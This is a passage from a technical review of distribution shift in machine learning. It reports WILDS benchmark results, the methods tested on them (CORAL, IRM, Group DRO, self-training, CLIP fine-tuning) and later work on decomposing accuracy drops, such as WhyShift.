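| Camelyon17: detect tumour tissue in a small patch of a slide | 3 hospitals | 1 hospital | Staining, scanning, patients |
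| RxRx1: identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in an image received | 33 experimental batches | 14 batches | Small differences in how each batch was run, such as temperature, humidity and the concentration of chemicals |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict the results of 128 laboratory tests from a molecule's structure | 44,930 scaffolds | 43,793 scaffolds | The scaffold, a structure that similar molecules share |
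| GlobalWheat: find the wheat heads in a photograph of a field | 18 sessions in Europe | 21 sessions in North America and Australia | Wheat varieties, planting density, growing conditions, light, sensors |

**iWildCam** has 182 classes, including an "empty" class that covers about a third of the photographs. Each camera has a fixed background and tends to photograph the same species, so a model can learn to associate a species with a place. Koh and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the drop in performance at new cameras. The score is macro F1, which gives rare and common species equal weight. It is the average over species of 2PR / (P + R), where R is the share of a species' photographs that the model identifies correctly and P is the share of the model's predictions of that species that are correct.

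**Camelyon17** contains about 450,000 patches from only 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also selected equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from each hospital, so the frequency of tumours doesn't change between hospitals. Earlier work found that the hospitals differ mainly in staining. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows the same types of tissue from several Camelyon centres side by side, and the tiles from one centre are markedly more purple than those from another.

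For **RxRx1**, the company Recursion ran the same experiment 51 times on four types of human cell. Nearly every batch contains every treatment, so the classes hardly change, but the mix of cell types does. This shows how much ordinary reweighting an unseen domain can involve. Ordinary training reached 29.9% accuracy on the test batches but only 19.4% on the validation batches, which are also unseen. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the validation batches having fewer cells of the most common training type and more of the rarest. This change in the mix of familiar cell types lowers accuracy by 10.5 points, about as much as the shift to new batches does.

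In **OGB-MolPCBA**, the training set has the largest scaffolds, with 7.8 molecules each on average, and every test scaffold has one molecule. Only 1.4% of the assay results are positive, and this share is similar in both sets, so the shift is mainly in the structure of the molecules. Models are scored by average precision, which summarizes how well they rank positive molecules above negative ones.

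**GlobalWheat** scores each photograph by dividing the number of correctly detected wheat heads by the total number of correct detections, missed heads and false detections. It then averages these scores over photographs and over sessions.

The next table gives the drop for ordinary training (ERM):

| Dataset | Without the shift | On unseen domains | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
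| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 (accuracy) | 39.8% | 29.9% | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (average precision) | 34.4% | 27.2% | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat (accuracy) | 63.3% | 49.6% | 13.7 |

The figures in the first column come from different kinds of comparison. For iWildCam and Camelyon17, they are scores on held-out images from the training domains. For OGB-MolPCBA, the researchers split the molecules at random. For RxRx1 and GlobalWheat, they moved half of the test images into the training set, removed as many of the old training images, and tested on the other half. (In RxRx1 this probably flatters the model, because the two halves show different spots in the same wells.)

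The choice of comparison makes a large difference for GlobalWheat. The gap would be 25.9 points if measured against the 77.1% accuracy on held-out European photographs, but almost half of that seems to come from fields in America and Australia being harder for any model, for instance because the wheat grows more densely. The drop also varied widely between sessions. At Saskatoon in Canada, a model trained only in Europe scored 77.1%, compared with 78.3% for a model that had seen other photographs from the same session, so in practice this field was hardly a new domain. In one session at Maricopa in the United States, the scores were 17.9% and 48.9%.

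On Camelyon17, moving a single labelled slide from the test hospital into the training set raised accuracy on the hospital's other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. None of the training methods the researchers tried raised accuracy as much.

### CORAL and IRM

Both methods split a neural network into a part that turns an input into numerical features and a classifier that predicts the label from those features. They add a penalty to the average training loss when the features behave differently in different domains.

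CORAL assumes that good features have the same distribution in every domain. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of examples from several domains and compute their features.
2. For each domain, calculate the mean μ of the features and their covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Add up the squared differences between domains.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average loss plus λ times this sum, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

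Apart from constant factors, the objective is

average loss + λ · Σ over pairs of domains a, b of [ ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖² ]

If one hospital's darker stain raises a feature's mean from 0.3 to 0.8, the penalty pushes the network to stop using that feature or to correct it for the stain.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead assumes that features may be more or less common in a new domain, but that the best classifier for them stays the same. Suppose 95% of the muddy scenes at one camera show pigs, compared with 60% at another. No single level of confidence in "pig" suits both cameras, so IRM penalizes the network for using mud. If a certain snout means a pig 98% of the time at both cameras, the network can use it without this penalty.

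Finding the best classifier for every domain at each training step would be too slow. The usual version of IRM multiplies the network's output scores by a number s, which makes the predictions more confident if it is above 1 and less confident if it is below 1. If a small change in s would lower a domain's loss, the classifier isn't the best one for that domain. The objective is therefore

Σ over domains d of [ L_d + λ · (slope of L_d as s changes, at s = 1)² ]

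where L_d is the average loss in domain d. A slope of zero is only a partial check, because it tests just one way of improving the classifier.

CORAL and IRM can both penalize useful features when class shares differ between domains. For example, a perfect pig detector is a feature that equals 1 for pigs and 0 for everything else. If pigs make up 40% of the photographs at one camera and 5% at another, the feature's means are 0.40 and 0.05, and CORAL penalizes it. IRM does not, since a 1 means a pig at both cameras. But when a photograph is too blurred to identify the animal with certainty, the probability of a pig depends, by Bayes' rule, on how common pigs are at that camera, so IRM can also penalize a useful feature.

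Koh and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training and with Group DRO, which here trained for the worst training domain:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| RxRx1 | 29.9% | 28.4% | 8.2% | 23.0% |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2% | 17.9% | 15.6% | 22.4% |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2% | not tested | not tested | 47.9% |

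(The GlobalWheat score for ERM differs from the one in the previous table because it covers the full test set.)

The only improvement is CORAL's 1.8 points on iWildCam, where three runs of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. iWildCam is also the dataset where the species shares most obviously contradict CORAL's assumption. On Camelyon17, where equal class shares remove that problem, CORAL did worst, so the plausibility of the assumption was a poor predictor of CORAL's results.

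Some of the failures have more specific causes. On OGB-MolPCBA, the CORAL and IRM penalties kept the models from learning even the training data. Average precision on the training set was 36.1% for ERM, 20.0% for CORAL and 15.9% for IRM. There are also only about eight molecules per scaffold, too few to estimate a domain's mean and covariance. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect that the standard code gives biased estimates of IRM's penalty when domains are small.

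The results on molecules may be due more to this set-up than to the methods. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, from a separate benchmark for graph data, reports results on a task with unseen molecular scaffolds, after a wider search for good settings. ERM scored 69.6, IRM 70.2 and CORAL 70.7, with standard deviations of more than 2 over ten runs. The penalties did no harm here but gave no clear benefit.

RxRx1 poses a more basic problem because, as Koh and colleagues point out, batch effects often work through the same biological processes as the treatments. For example, cells may grow faster in a batch with a higher concentration of nutrients, and a genetic treatment that activates growth genes can have the same effect. Removing every difference between batches would therefore also remove some of the signal that identifies the treatment. Batches with different cell types make this harder, because some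 of the differences between them are real biological differences.

### Equal class weights on iWildCam

Species shares differ between cameras, so class weights might help. Koh and colleagues tested this by reweighting the training photographs so that every class had the same total weight. The 129,809 training photographs average about 713 per class, so each photograph of a species with only ten would get a weight of about 71. If a third of the photographs are empty, each empty one would get a weight of less than 0.02.

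The reweighted model had a macro F1 of 26.2 on new cameras, compared with 31.0 for ERM, and 42.2 on familiar cameras, compared with 47.0. Average accuracy on new cameras also fell, from 71.6% to 68.8%. Reweighting can lower macro F1 even though the metric counts every species equally, because F1 falls when a model predicts a rare species too often, and large weights on a handful of photographs encourage that. Macro F1 fell by 4.8 points on both familiar and new cameras, so the weights seem to have harmed the model in general rather than its ability to generalize to new places.

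The experiment rules out only the simplest class weights, which give every species an equal share. No real camera has that mix of species. Better weights would need an estimate of the mix at each new camera. The confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues could not reliably provide that estimate, because a species' photographs also change with the background, light and angle. In the original WILDS experiments, sampling classes equally did help on CivilComments, where the training and test comments came from the same source.

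### Choosing a model and the luck of the run

Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. When the test domain is new, these data can come either from the training domains (in-distribution or ID validation) or from yet another unseen domain (out-of-distribution or OOD validation). An earlier study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on DomainBed, a collection of domain generalization tests, found that ID validation led to better results on new domains. Koh and colleagues found OOD validation to be as good or better:

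| Score on unseen domains | Chosen by ID validation | Chosen by OOD validation |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8% | 70.3% |

On the four hybrid datasets, the two choices differed by less than a point. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement with DomainBed. WILDS datasets tend to have many domains, so an unseen validation domain is fairly representative of the test domains. DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs, so accuracy on one may be a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Camelyon17 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has only five hospitals but shows the largest benefit from OOD validation. However, that benefit is 4.5 points, slightly less than two standard errors with ten runs each, so it may be partly due to chance.

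*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) warns that tests can leak information about the supposedly unseen domain in two ways. The first is "oracle" selection, which picks the model by its score on the test domain itself. WILDS avoids this by keeping separate validation domains. The second is pretraining on ImageNet, whose photographs may resemble the test domain. The WILDS baselines for iWildCam, RxRx1 and GlobalWheat all start from ImageNet-pretrained networks.

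Accuracy at a validation hospital can be a poor guide to accuracy at a test hospital. On Camelyon17, models trained in the ordinary way reached 84.9% accuracy at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital. Over ten runs that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the examples, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, about twice that at the validation hospital. Some runs did well at both hospitals, but nothing in the training or validation data reliably identified them in advance.

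This variation limits what the comparison of methods can show. The standard error of an average over ten runs is 6.4 / √10, or about 2.0 points. Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points could easily be chance, but CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points is more than three standard errors. With only three runs each, two equally good methods would often differ by five points, so WILDS specifies ten runs on this dataset. Repeating the training doesn't show how results would vary between hospitals, and that variation can't be estimated from one test hospital. The 14.6-point difference between the validation and test hospitals suggests that it could be large.

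### WILDS 2.0 and unlabelled data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. Hospitals, for example, have many slides that no pathologist has annotated, and most camera-trap photographs have no species label. The extension left out RxRx1, because such data are not typically available for it, and Py150, because the code supplies the labels. The labelled data and evaluation metrics stayed the same, so earlier results remain directly comparable, as the WILDS website notes.

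The new data for iWildCam come from 3,215 additional cameras, not from the test cameras. For Camelyon17, GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA, the new data include unlabelled examples from the test domains. Training on these examples brings the test domains' inputs, such as the purple slides in Camelyon17, inside the training support, although their labels are still missing.

The researchers tested three families of methods:

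- **Matching the domains.** CORAL now makes the features of the labelled and unlabelled data similar. DANN trains a second network to tell the two apart and adjusts the features until it fails.
- **Self-training.** The model labels the new examples itself and then learns from its own labels. Pseudo-Label does this continually. FixMatch also requires the same answer for a slightly and a heavily altered version of an image. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" model fully, has it label the data, and then trains a "student" on altered images with those labels.
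- **Self-supervised pretraining.** SwAV first learns features from unlabelled images by sorting them into clusters and requiring altered versions of an image to land in the same cluster. Ordinary training on the labelled images follows.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | GlobalWheat | OGB-MolPCBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, unaltered inputs | 30.6 | 70.8% | 50.5% | 28.3% |
| ERM, altered images | 32.2 | 82.0% | – | – |
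| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9% | – | 26.6% |
| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4% | – | 20.4% |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7% | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0% | – | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 27.5% |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4% | – | – |

Among these four datasets, unlabelled data helped only on Camelyon17. With SwAV, accuracy there was 92.3% at the training hospitals and 91.4% at the test hospital, so the gap nearly disappeared. The standard deviation between runs also fell, from 7.4 points to 2.0. Outside these four, Noisy Student and SwAV improved the worst-region score on the satellite images of FMoW.

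Much of the gain on Camelyon17 required no unlabelled data. Randomly changing the colours and other properties of the training images raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. These changes rely on the assumption that a tumour remains a tumour whatever the colour of the stain, so a labelled pink slide can become a labelled purple one. Altering images in this way extends the training support, which reweighting the training data cannot do, but it requires knowing which changes preserve the label. Cropping a wheat photograph can cut off some of the heads that the model has to find, and such techniques are less developed for molecules, so the researchers used no alterations on those two datasets.

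On iWildCam, adding four times as many unlabelled photographs as labelled ones did not improve the score. The lack of labels seems to be the reason, because training on more labelled cameras, using the true labels of the extra photographs, raised the score at new cameras from 32.2 to 44.0. The score at familiar cameras rose less, from 47.0 to 54.6, so the gap shrank from 14.8 to 10.6.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues also ran these methods on DomainNet, an older test in which models learn from photographs and then classify sketches. All of them except CORAL beat ordinary training, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the weak results on WILDS. FixMatch did very well on sketches but scored 11 points below ordinary training on Camelyon17. FixMatch uses the model's own labels from the start of training, when many are wrong, whereas Noisy Student uses labels from a teacher model that has finished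 training.

### Large pretrained models on iWildCam

Pretraining on a very large collection of images can extend the support of a model's training data to inputs that would otherwise fall outside it. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, is a common starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis et al., 2026) compares several ways of adapting CLIP to iWildCam. The first row of the table repeats the 2021 baseline, a smaller network pretrained on ImageNet.

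| Model | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 baseline, ordinary training | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| CLIP, no further training | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 |
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| CLIP, StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.0 |
| CLIP, SAE-FT | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |

The gap between familiar and unseen cameras is 4.4 points smaller for CLIP with ordinary fine-tuning than for the 2021 baseline. The score at familiar cameras barely changed, so the smaller gap reflects a gain in robustness rather than a general rise in both scores. However, the networks differ in design as well as in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Without any training on camera photographs, CLIP has almost no gap, but its scores are also very low.

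The newer methods improved both scores by similar amounts. Morelli and colleagues' method, SAE-FT, aims to preserve what CLIP learned before fine-tuning. It first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks CLIP's representation of an image into a few active features, many of them recognizable concepts such as "ladder". During fine-tuning, it penalizes features that were inactive in the original model, so the network mostly changes the importance of existing ones. SAE-FT scored 2.4 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning at familiar cameras and 2.5 points higher at new ones. The ranking at the top is uncertain because SAE-FT's score at new cameras had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, and the figures for ordinary fine-tuning and StarFT come from an earlier paper.

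Network size may matter more than the training method. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a list of scores collected from papers, includes a 2022 score of 46.0 for FLYP, which continues CLIP's caption matching during fine-tuning. That result used a larger version of the network and more detailed images. With the smaller version, FLYP scored 36.6 in the comparison by Morelli and colleagues. The list also includes a score of 41.4 for ordinary training of a large network. It has no scores for familiar cameras, so it can't show whether the gap shrank further.

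Models that handle both images and text have also lost accuracy in related tests. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested models small enough to run on a camera in the field. All were less accurate on field images than on clean photographs, by 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained specially on species, was at least 33 points more accurate than every general model, but its drop of 18.0 points was statistically indistinguishable from the best general model's drop of 22.3. Specialized training raised both scores here without clearly narrowing the gap. The test compares clean images with poor ones, not one set of cameras with another, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those for iWildCam.

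### Newer results on tissue, cells, molecules and wheat

Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists four results from 2024, between 92.1% and 95.4%. Three exceed the 93.2% that the 2021 baseline reached at its training hospitals. The fourth, 92.1%, is slightly lower and comes from ordinary training with image alterations chosen for this task. The original gap has therefore closed on this one test hospital. The newest leading results on the list are from 2024.

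Newer, broader studies of pathology models have less reassuring results. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) compared large pretrained models on the same tissue scanned by different machines and found that the output could depend on the scanner. They reduced this bias by adding a term to the loss during fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains from correcting models after pretraining.

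*HERO* (2026) presents a model pretrained on 500 million image tiles from about 575,000 slides. It was more robust to changes of centre, scanner and stain than the other models compared, but performed about as well as they did on individual tiles. This suggests that robustness can improve without a general rise in accuracy. These studies don't report WILDS scores, so they can't extend the record of those scores past 2024.

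*Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (Tong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far on RxRx1. Its method builds on adaptive batch normalization, a simple correction that takes each feature, subtracts its mean over all images from the same plate of cells, and divides by its standard deviation over those images. This removes a batch effect that shifts or stretches a feature equally for every image. The correction suits RxRx1 because every batch contains nearly the same treatments, so a difference between the averages of two batches with the same cell type must come mostly from how the experiments were run. Applied to wildlife camera images, the same correction could erase real differences in which animals live at each location.

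Tong and colleagues add an adversary that generates new batch effects during training. It changes the mean and spread of a batch's features to maximize the loss, and the network learns to classify both the original and altered features. Other loss terms keep the treatments distinguishable and the two sets of predictions similar. Unlike the adversary in DRO, which can only reweight existing examples, this one can move them to regions without training data. Whether that helps depends on how closely the generated effects resemble real ones. A better score on new batches doesn't necessarily mean that the gap between new and familiar batches has shrunk, since the score on familiar batches may have risen too.

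The baseline's low accuracy on RxRx1 is partly due to how the benchmark was set up. In an earlier competition with the original data, the best entries were almost perfectly accurate on the same test batches. Those entries used six colour channels instead of three, larger networks, and labels for some control samples in the test batches. Some also ruled out duplicate answers, since each treatment normally appears only once per batch. Koh and colleagues discourage this because it improves accuracy without making the model better at recognising cells from a new batch.

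The GlobalWheat and OGB-MolPCBA scores given here date from 2021. The wheat models had ImageNet pretraining at most, so these results don't show whether much larger pretrained models would narrow the gap on either dataset.

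## Shifts that WILDS does not test, and how to test for them

WILDS scores a model on recorded sources and groups, so a model can do well on the benchmark and still fail on a kind of data that nobody recorded. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 tissue patches from a test hospital contain a fold, and the model gets every one of them wrong. These errors lower its accuracy by only 3 percentage points, and if nobody recorded which patches have folds, nobody could tell from the scores that folds are the problem. At a hospital where half the patches have folds, the same model would be wrong on at least half the patches.

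Koh and colleagues treat every test distribution as a mixture of domains, each with a fixed data distribution, which excludes changes within a domain. They also left out datasets whose shifts barely lowered accuracy, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often a recorded shift is harmless.

Duchi and Namkoong propose training against the worst subset of a given size. This is a partial answer, because it limits the loss in every group of at least that size, named or not. But when each prediction is either right or wrong, the limit is often too weak to use. A model trained the ordinary way misclassified 7.8% of the CivilComments test set, so the error rate in the worst tenth of the comments is 78%, and the limit for any group smaller than 7.8% of the comments is 100%. On FMoW, the error rate on later images was 47%, so the limit is 100% for any group smaller than 47% of those images. The guarantee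 also covers only the kinds of data that the training distribution contains.

### Shifts inside a minority group

Worst-group accuracy is a safe minimum only if each group's contents stay the same. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when they don't. They took three image datasets and changed one small group in each, so that its test images differed from its training images:

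| Dataset and task | Changed group | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST: tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 | Red digits from 5 to 9 | Upright | Rotated by 90° |
| Waterbirds: tell water birds from land birds | Water birds on land backgrounds | Waterfowl, such as mallards | Seabirds, such as gulls |
| CelebA: recognise blond hair | Blond men | Without glasses | With glasses |

They compared their own method with four others that use group labels. Besides Group DRO, these were LISA, which blends pairs of images; DFR, which retrains on equal numbers from every group; and PDE, which starts from a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original data and after the change:

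| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% → 65.9% | 94.1% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% → 42.9% | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% |
| DFR | 59.8% → 28.0% | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% |
| PDE | 72.6% → 65.3% | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% |
| New method | 73.6% → 71.8% | 95.1% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% |

(The original Waterbirds labels count three species of land bird as water birds. Jo and colleagues corrected this in the original data only for Group DRO and their own method, so the Waterbirds drops for the other three are probably too small.)

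On CelebA, the four existing methods lost 29 to 35 points. Group DRO's average accuracy hardly moved, from 92.6% to 92.4%, because blond men make up less than 1% of the data. The CMNIST results are more mixed. LISA and DFR lost about 30 points each, but Group DRO and PDE lost about seven, which is less than the standard deviation over their three runs. (About 75% is the best possible overall accuracy there, since a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong.)

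The drop on Waterbirds may have been small because only the birds on land backgrounds changed, so the models could still learn what seabirds look like from the ones on water. In CelebA, removing the blond men with glasses may have made the models worse. Every man with glasses in the training set now had hair of another colour, so a model could learn to treat glasses on a man as a sign that he isn't blond. Jo and colleagues found that Group DRO did tend to focus on the face or the glasses in the test images it got wrong. But blond men with glasses are rare in CelebA, so these scores were probably computed from few images.

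No reweighting of the training images could have prepared the models for this change, because none of those images showed a blond man with glasses. Jo and colleagues therefore let the adversary move examples as well as reweight groups. Their "hierarchical ambiguity set" contains every distribution of the form

Σ β_g Q_g, with each Q_g within a distance ε_g of P_g

where the group shares β_g can take any values and P_g is the training distribution of group g. The distance is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the version used here, no example may move farther than ε_g, and its label stays the same. An f-divergence would only allow reweighting.

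In practice, training adds one step to Group DRO. Before computing the loss on an image, the algorithm shifts the network's internal features for that image in the direction that raises the loss, by at most ε_g = ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group. The limit is therefore larger for smaller groups. In CelebA, the features of the 1,387 blond men can move about seven times as far as those of the 71,629 women who aren't blond.

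Choosing ε is harder, since nobody knows in advance how far a group will shift. Jo and colleagues sort each group's images by similarity, hold out each end in turn, and choose the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the held-out minority images. On Waterbirds, the two ends contained long-beaked and short-beaked birds, a difference the group labels don't record.

The new method still lost 18 points on CelebA, and it also needs someone to have recorded the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* avoids that requirement by clustering. It studies tabular foundation models, which are pretrained to predict the label of a new row in a table by comparing it with labelled rows. In a simulation, two groups each made up 45% of the labelled rows and two others each made up 5%. When the groups had equal shares of the test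 data, the model TabPFN was right about 66% of the time on average but only 31% of the time in the worst group. Attention is the weight the model puts on each labelled row, and for a typical row from a small group, only 23% of it went to rows from the same group.

The proposed remedy clusters the model's internal representations within each class and runs Group DRO on the clusters, changing only 0.016% of the model's parameters. The typical share of attention on the row's own group rose to 56%. On five real datasets, the method had a higher average worst-group accuracy than the other methods that use no group labels. But the researchers could only score it on recorded groups, so these results don't show how well the clusters match unknown groups.

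### Splitting a drop in accuracy into its causes

A low score on new data doesn't reveal which kind of shift caused it. The three-part decomposition by Cai and colleagues can separate the causes. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the training label rule, and R_Q(x) its average loss under the target's rule. Let P, Q and S stand for the training inputs, the target inputs and a shared distribution between them. The three parts are

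harder familiar inputs = average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P

changed label rule = average of R_Q over S − average of R_P over S

rare or new inputs = average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S

They add up to the total increase in loss. The density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so S covers only inputs that occur in both distributions.

Nobody has samples from S, but a classifier can create them by reweighting:

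1. Pool equal numbers of training and target inputs, and train a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that input x came from the target.
2. Give each training example the weight π(x) and each target example the weight 1 − π(x). Examples that the classifier confidently assigns to their own source get almost no weight.
3. Compute the model's weighted average loss on both sets, which estimates the two averages over S. (Unequal sample sizes need a correction by Bayes' rule.)

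In the first garden-camera example, 90% of the training photographs and 50% of the test photographs were taken by day, and the error rates were 4% by day and 30% at night. The value of π is 0.36 by day and 0.83 at night, and the shared distribution is 79% day photographs, which gives an error of 9.4%. The overall error rises from 6.6% on the training distribution to 17% on the test distribution. Of that rise, 2.8 points count as due to harder familiar inputs, 7.6 to rare or new inputs, and none to a changed label rule.

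So most of the drop counts as "rare or new", even though a tenth of the training photographs were taken at night and reweighting could use them. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between the two input parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The same thing happened in one of their own cases, as the table shows in percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Case | Harder familiar inputs | Changed label rule | Rare or new inputs |
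|---|---|---|---|
| Employment: West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Employment: people up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Employment: too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| FMoW, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| FMoW, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In the first case, the researchers deliberately left education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded facts had different chances of being employed in the two states. The decomposition correctly attributed most of the loss to the label rule. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, without new training data from Maryland.

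When the training data contained nobody over 25, collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though "rare or new inputs" was the largest part of the loss.

The FMoW rows help explain why DANN, which makes features look alike across domains, failed on a WILDS dataset. For both models, Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to the network's features instead of the raw images. DANN reduced the drop due to changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7. But the relationship between its features and the labels no longer held on the later images, which added 5.3 points to the drop, so the total was almost as large as without DANN.

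The method compares only two distributions at a time. It also works only for average losses, so it can't explain a drop in worst-group accuracy or macro F1.

### WhyShift and changes in the label rule

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this decomposition to tabular data. Its benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, recently moved house or have public health insurance. It also uses data on taxi rides and road accidents. Most of the shifts are between states or cities, and a few are between years.

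The paper compares 169 pairs of training and target data from seven settings. Its main text says that accuracy fell by more than 8 points in all 169 pairs, and it attributes 80% of them mainly to a changed label rule. However, the appendix shows that the 169 are all the pairs, including those with smaller losses. Among the pairs that did lose more than 8 points, the changed label rule accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% and over 60% of it in 70.2%. The main finding still holds, but it applies to large drops in these datasets, not to all shifts.

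The table shows one pair from each setting. R² measures how well a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on the target, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each.

| Prediction task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Share due to the label rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house: Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
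| Taxi rides: New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance: Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents: California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance: 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income: younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last shift by changing the age mix. In the two cases where changes in the inputs dominate, the models that do best on familiar data also tend to do best on the target data, but performance on familiar data predicts target performance much less well where the label rule changed.

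Reweighting can do less when the relationship between features and labels changes. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain job, age and education earn more than $50,000 in California, but only 30% do in Puerto Rico. Giving these people more or less weight in the California training data doesn't change the 60%. No single prediction for them is best in both places, because predicting an income above $50,000 is right 60% of the time in California but only 30% of the time in Puerto Rico.

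Weights that also depend on the label could fix this in principle. Giving the high earners among these people a weight of 0.5 and the others 1.75 lowers the share of high earners from 60% to 30%. But choosing those weights requires knowledge of incomes in Puerto Rico, without which an adversary can only guess the direction of the change. Even these weights can't give an input a new label if it always has the same one in training.

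Simple class weights may still recover some of the loss that WhyShift attributes to a changed label rule. In the Californian data, 41% of people earn more than $50,000, compared with 11% in the Puerto Rican data. When classes overlap, the decomposition counts such a change in class shares as a changed label rule. The class-balancing methods in WhyShift would not have corrected this, because they make the class shares equal, which raises the proportion of high earners from 41% to 50% instead of lowering it toward 11%.

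Liu and colleagues also looked for the people to whom the changed rule applied. They trained one model on each state's data, with both sets reweighted to the shared distribution, then used a shallow decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The largest differences between California and Puerto Rico were among college-educated people working long hours in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added a census question on English proficiency, which raised the model's accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.8% to 79.7%. The same question brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a useful feature for one target may not help with another. Labelling 250 people from the region the tree found also helped more than labelling 250 random Puerto Ricans.

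Robust training had no comparable effect. In a revised version of the study, *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the robust methods were no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the set of distributions that a DRO method guarded against. One reason, Namkoong writes in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, is that the worst-case distributions didn't resemble any real state. Models trained on such a distribution did better in the worst of 50 target states, but their overall accuracy across the states fell a lot.

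*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 pairs of states and proposes using a language model's representation of each row as extra input features. It attributes the frequent changes in label rules in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the label. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a hidden confounder changes, the distribution of inputs, the class shares and the label rule can all change at once. Covariate-shift and label-shift methods each assume that one relationship between inputs and labels stays fixed, so both can fail.

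Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data in which the label rises with the input within each environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower labels overall. A model trained on the pooled data predicted lower labels for higher inputs, and IRM and Group DRO made similar mistakes. Adding the average and spread of each environment's inputs as features corrected the direction of this relationship, and adding a variable related to the hidden factor improved the predictions further.

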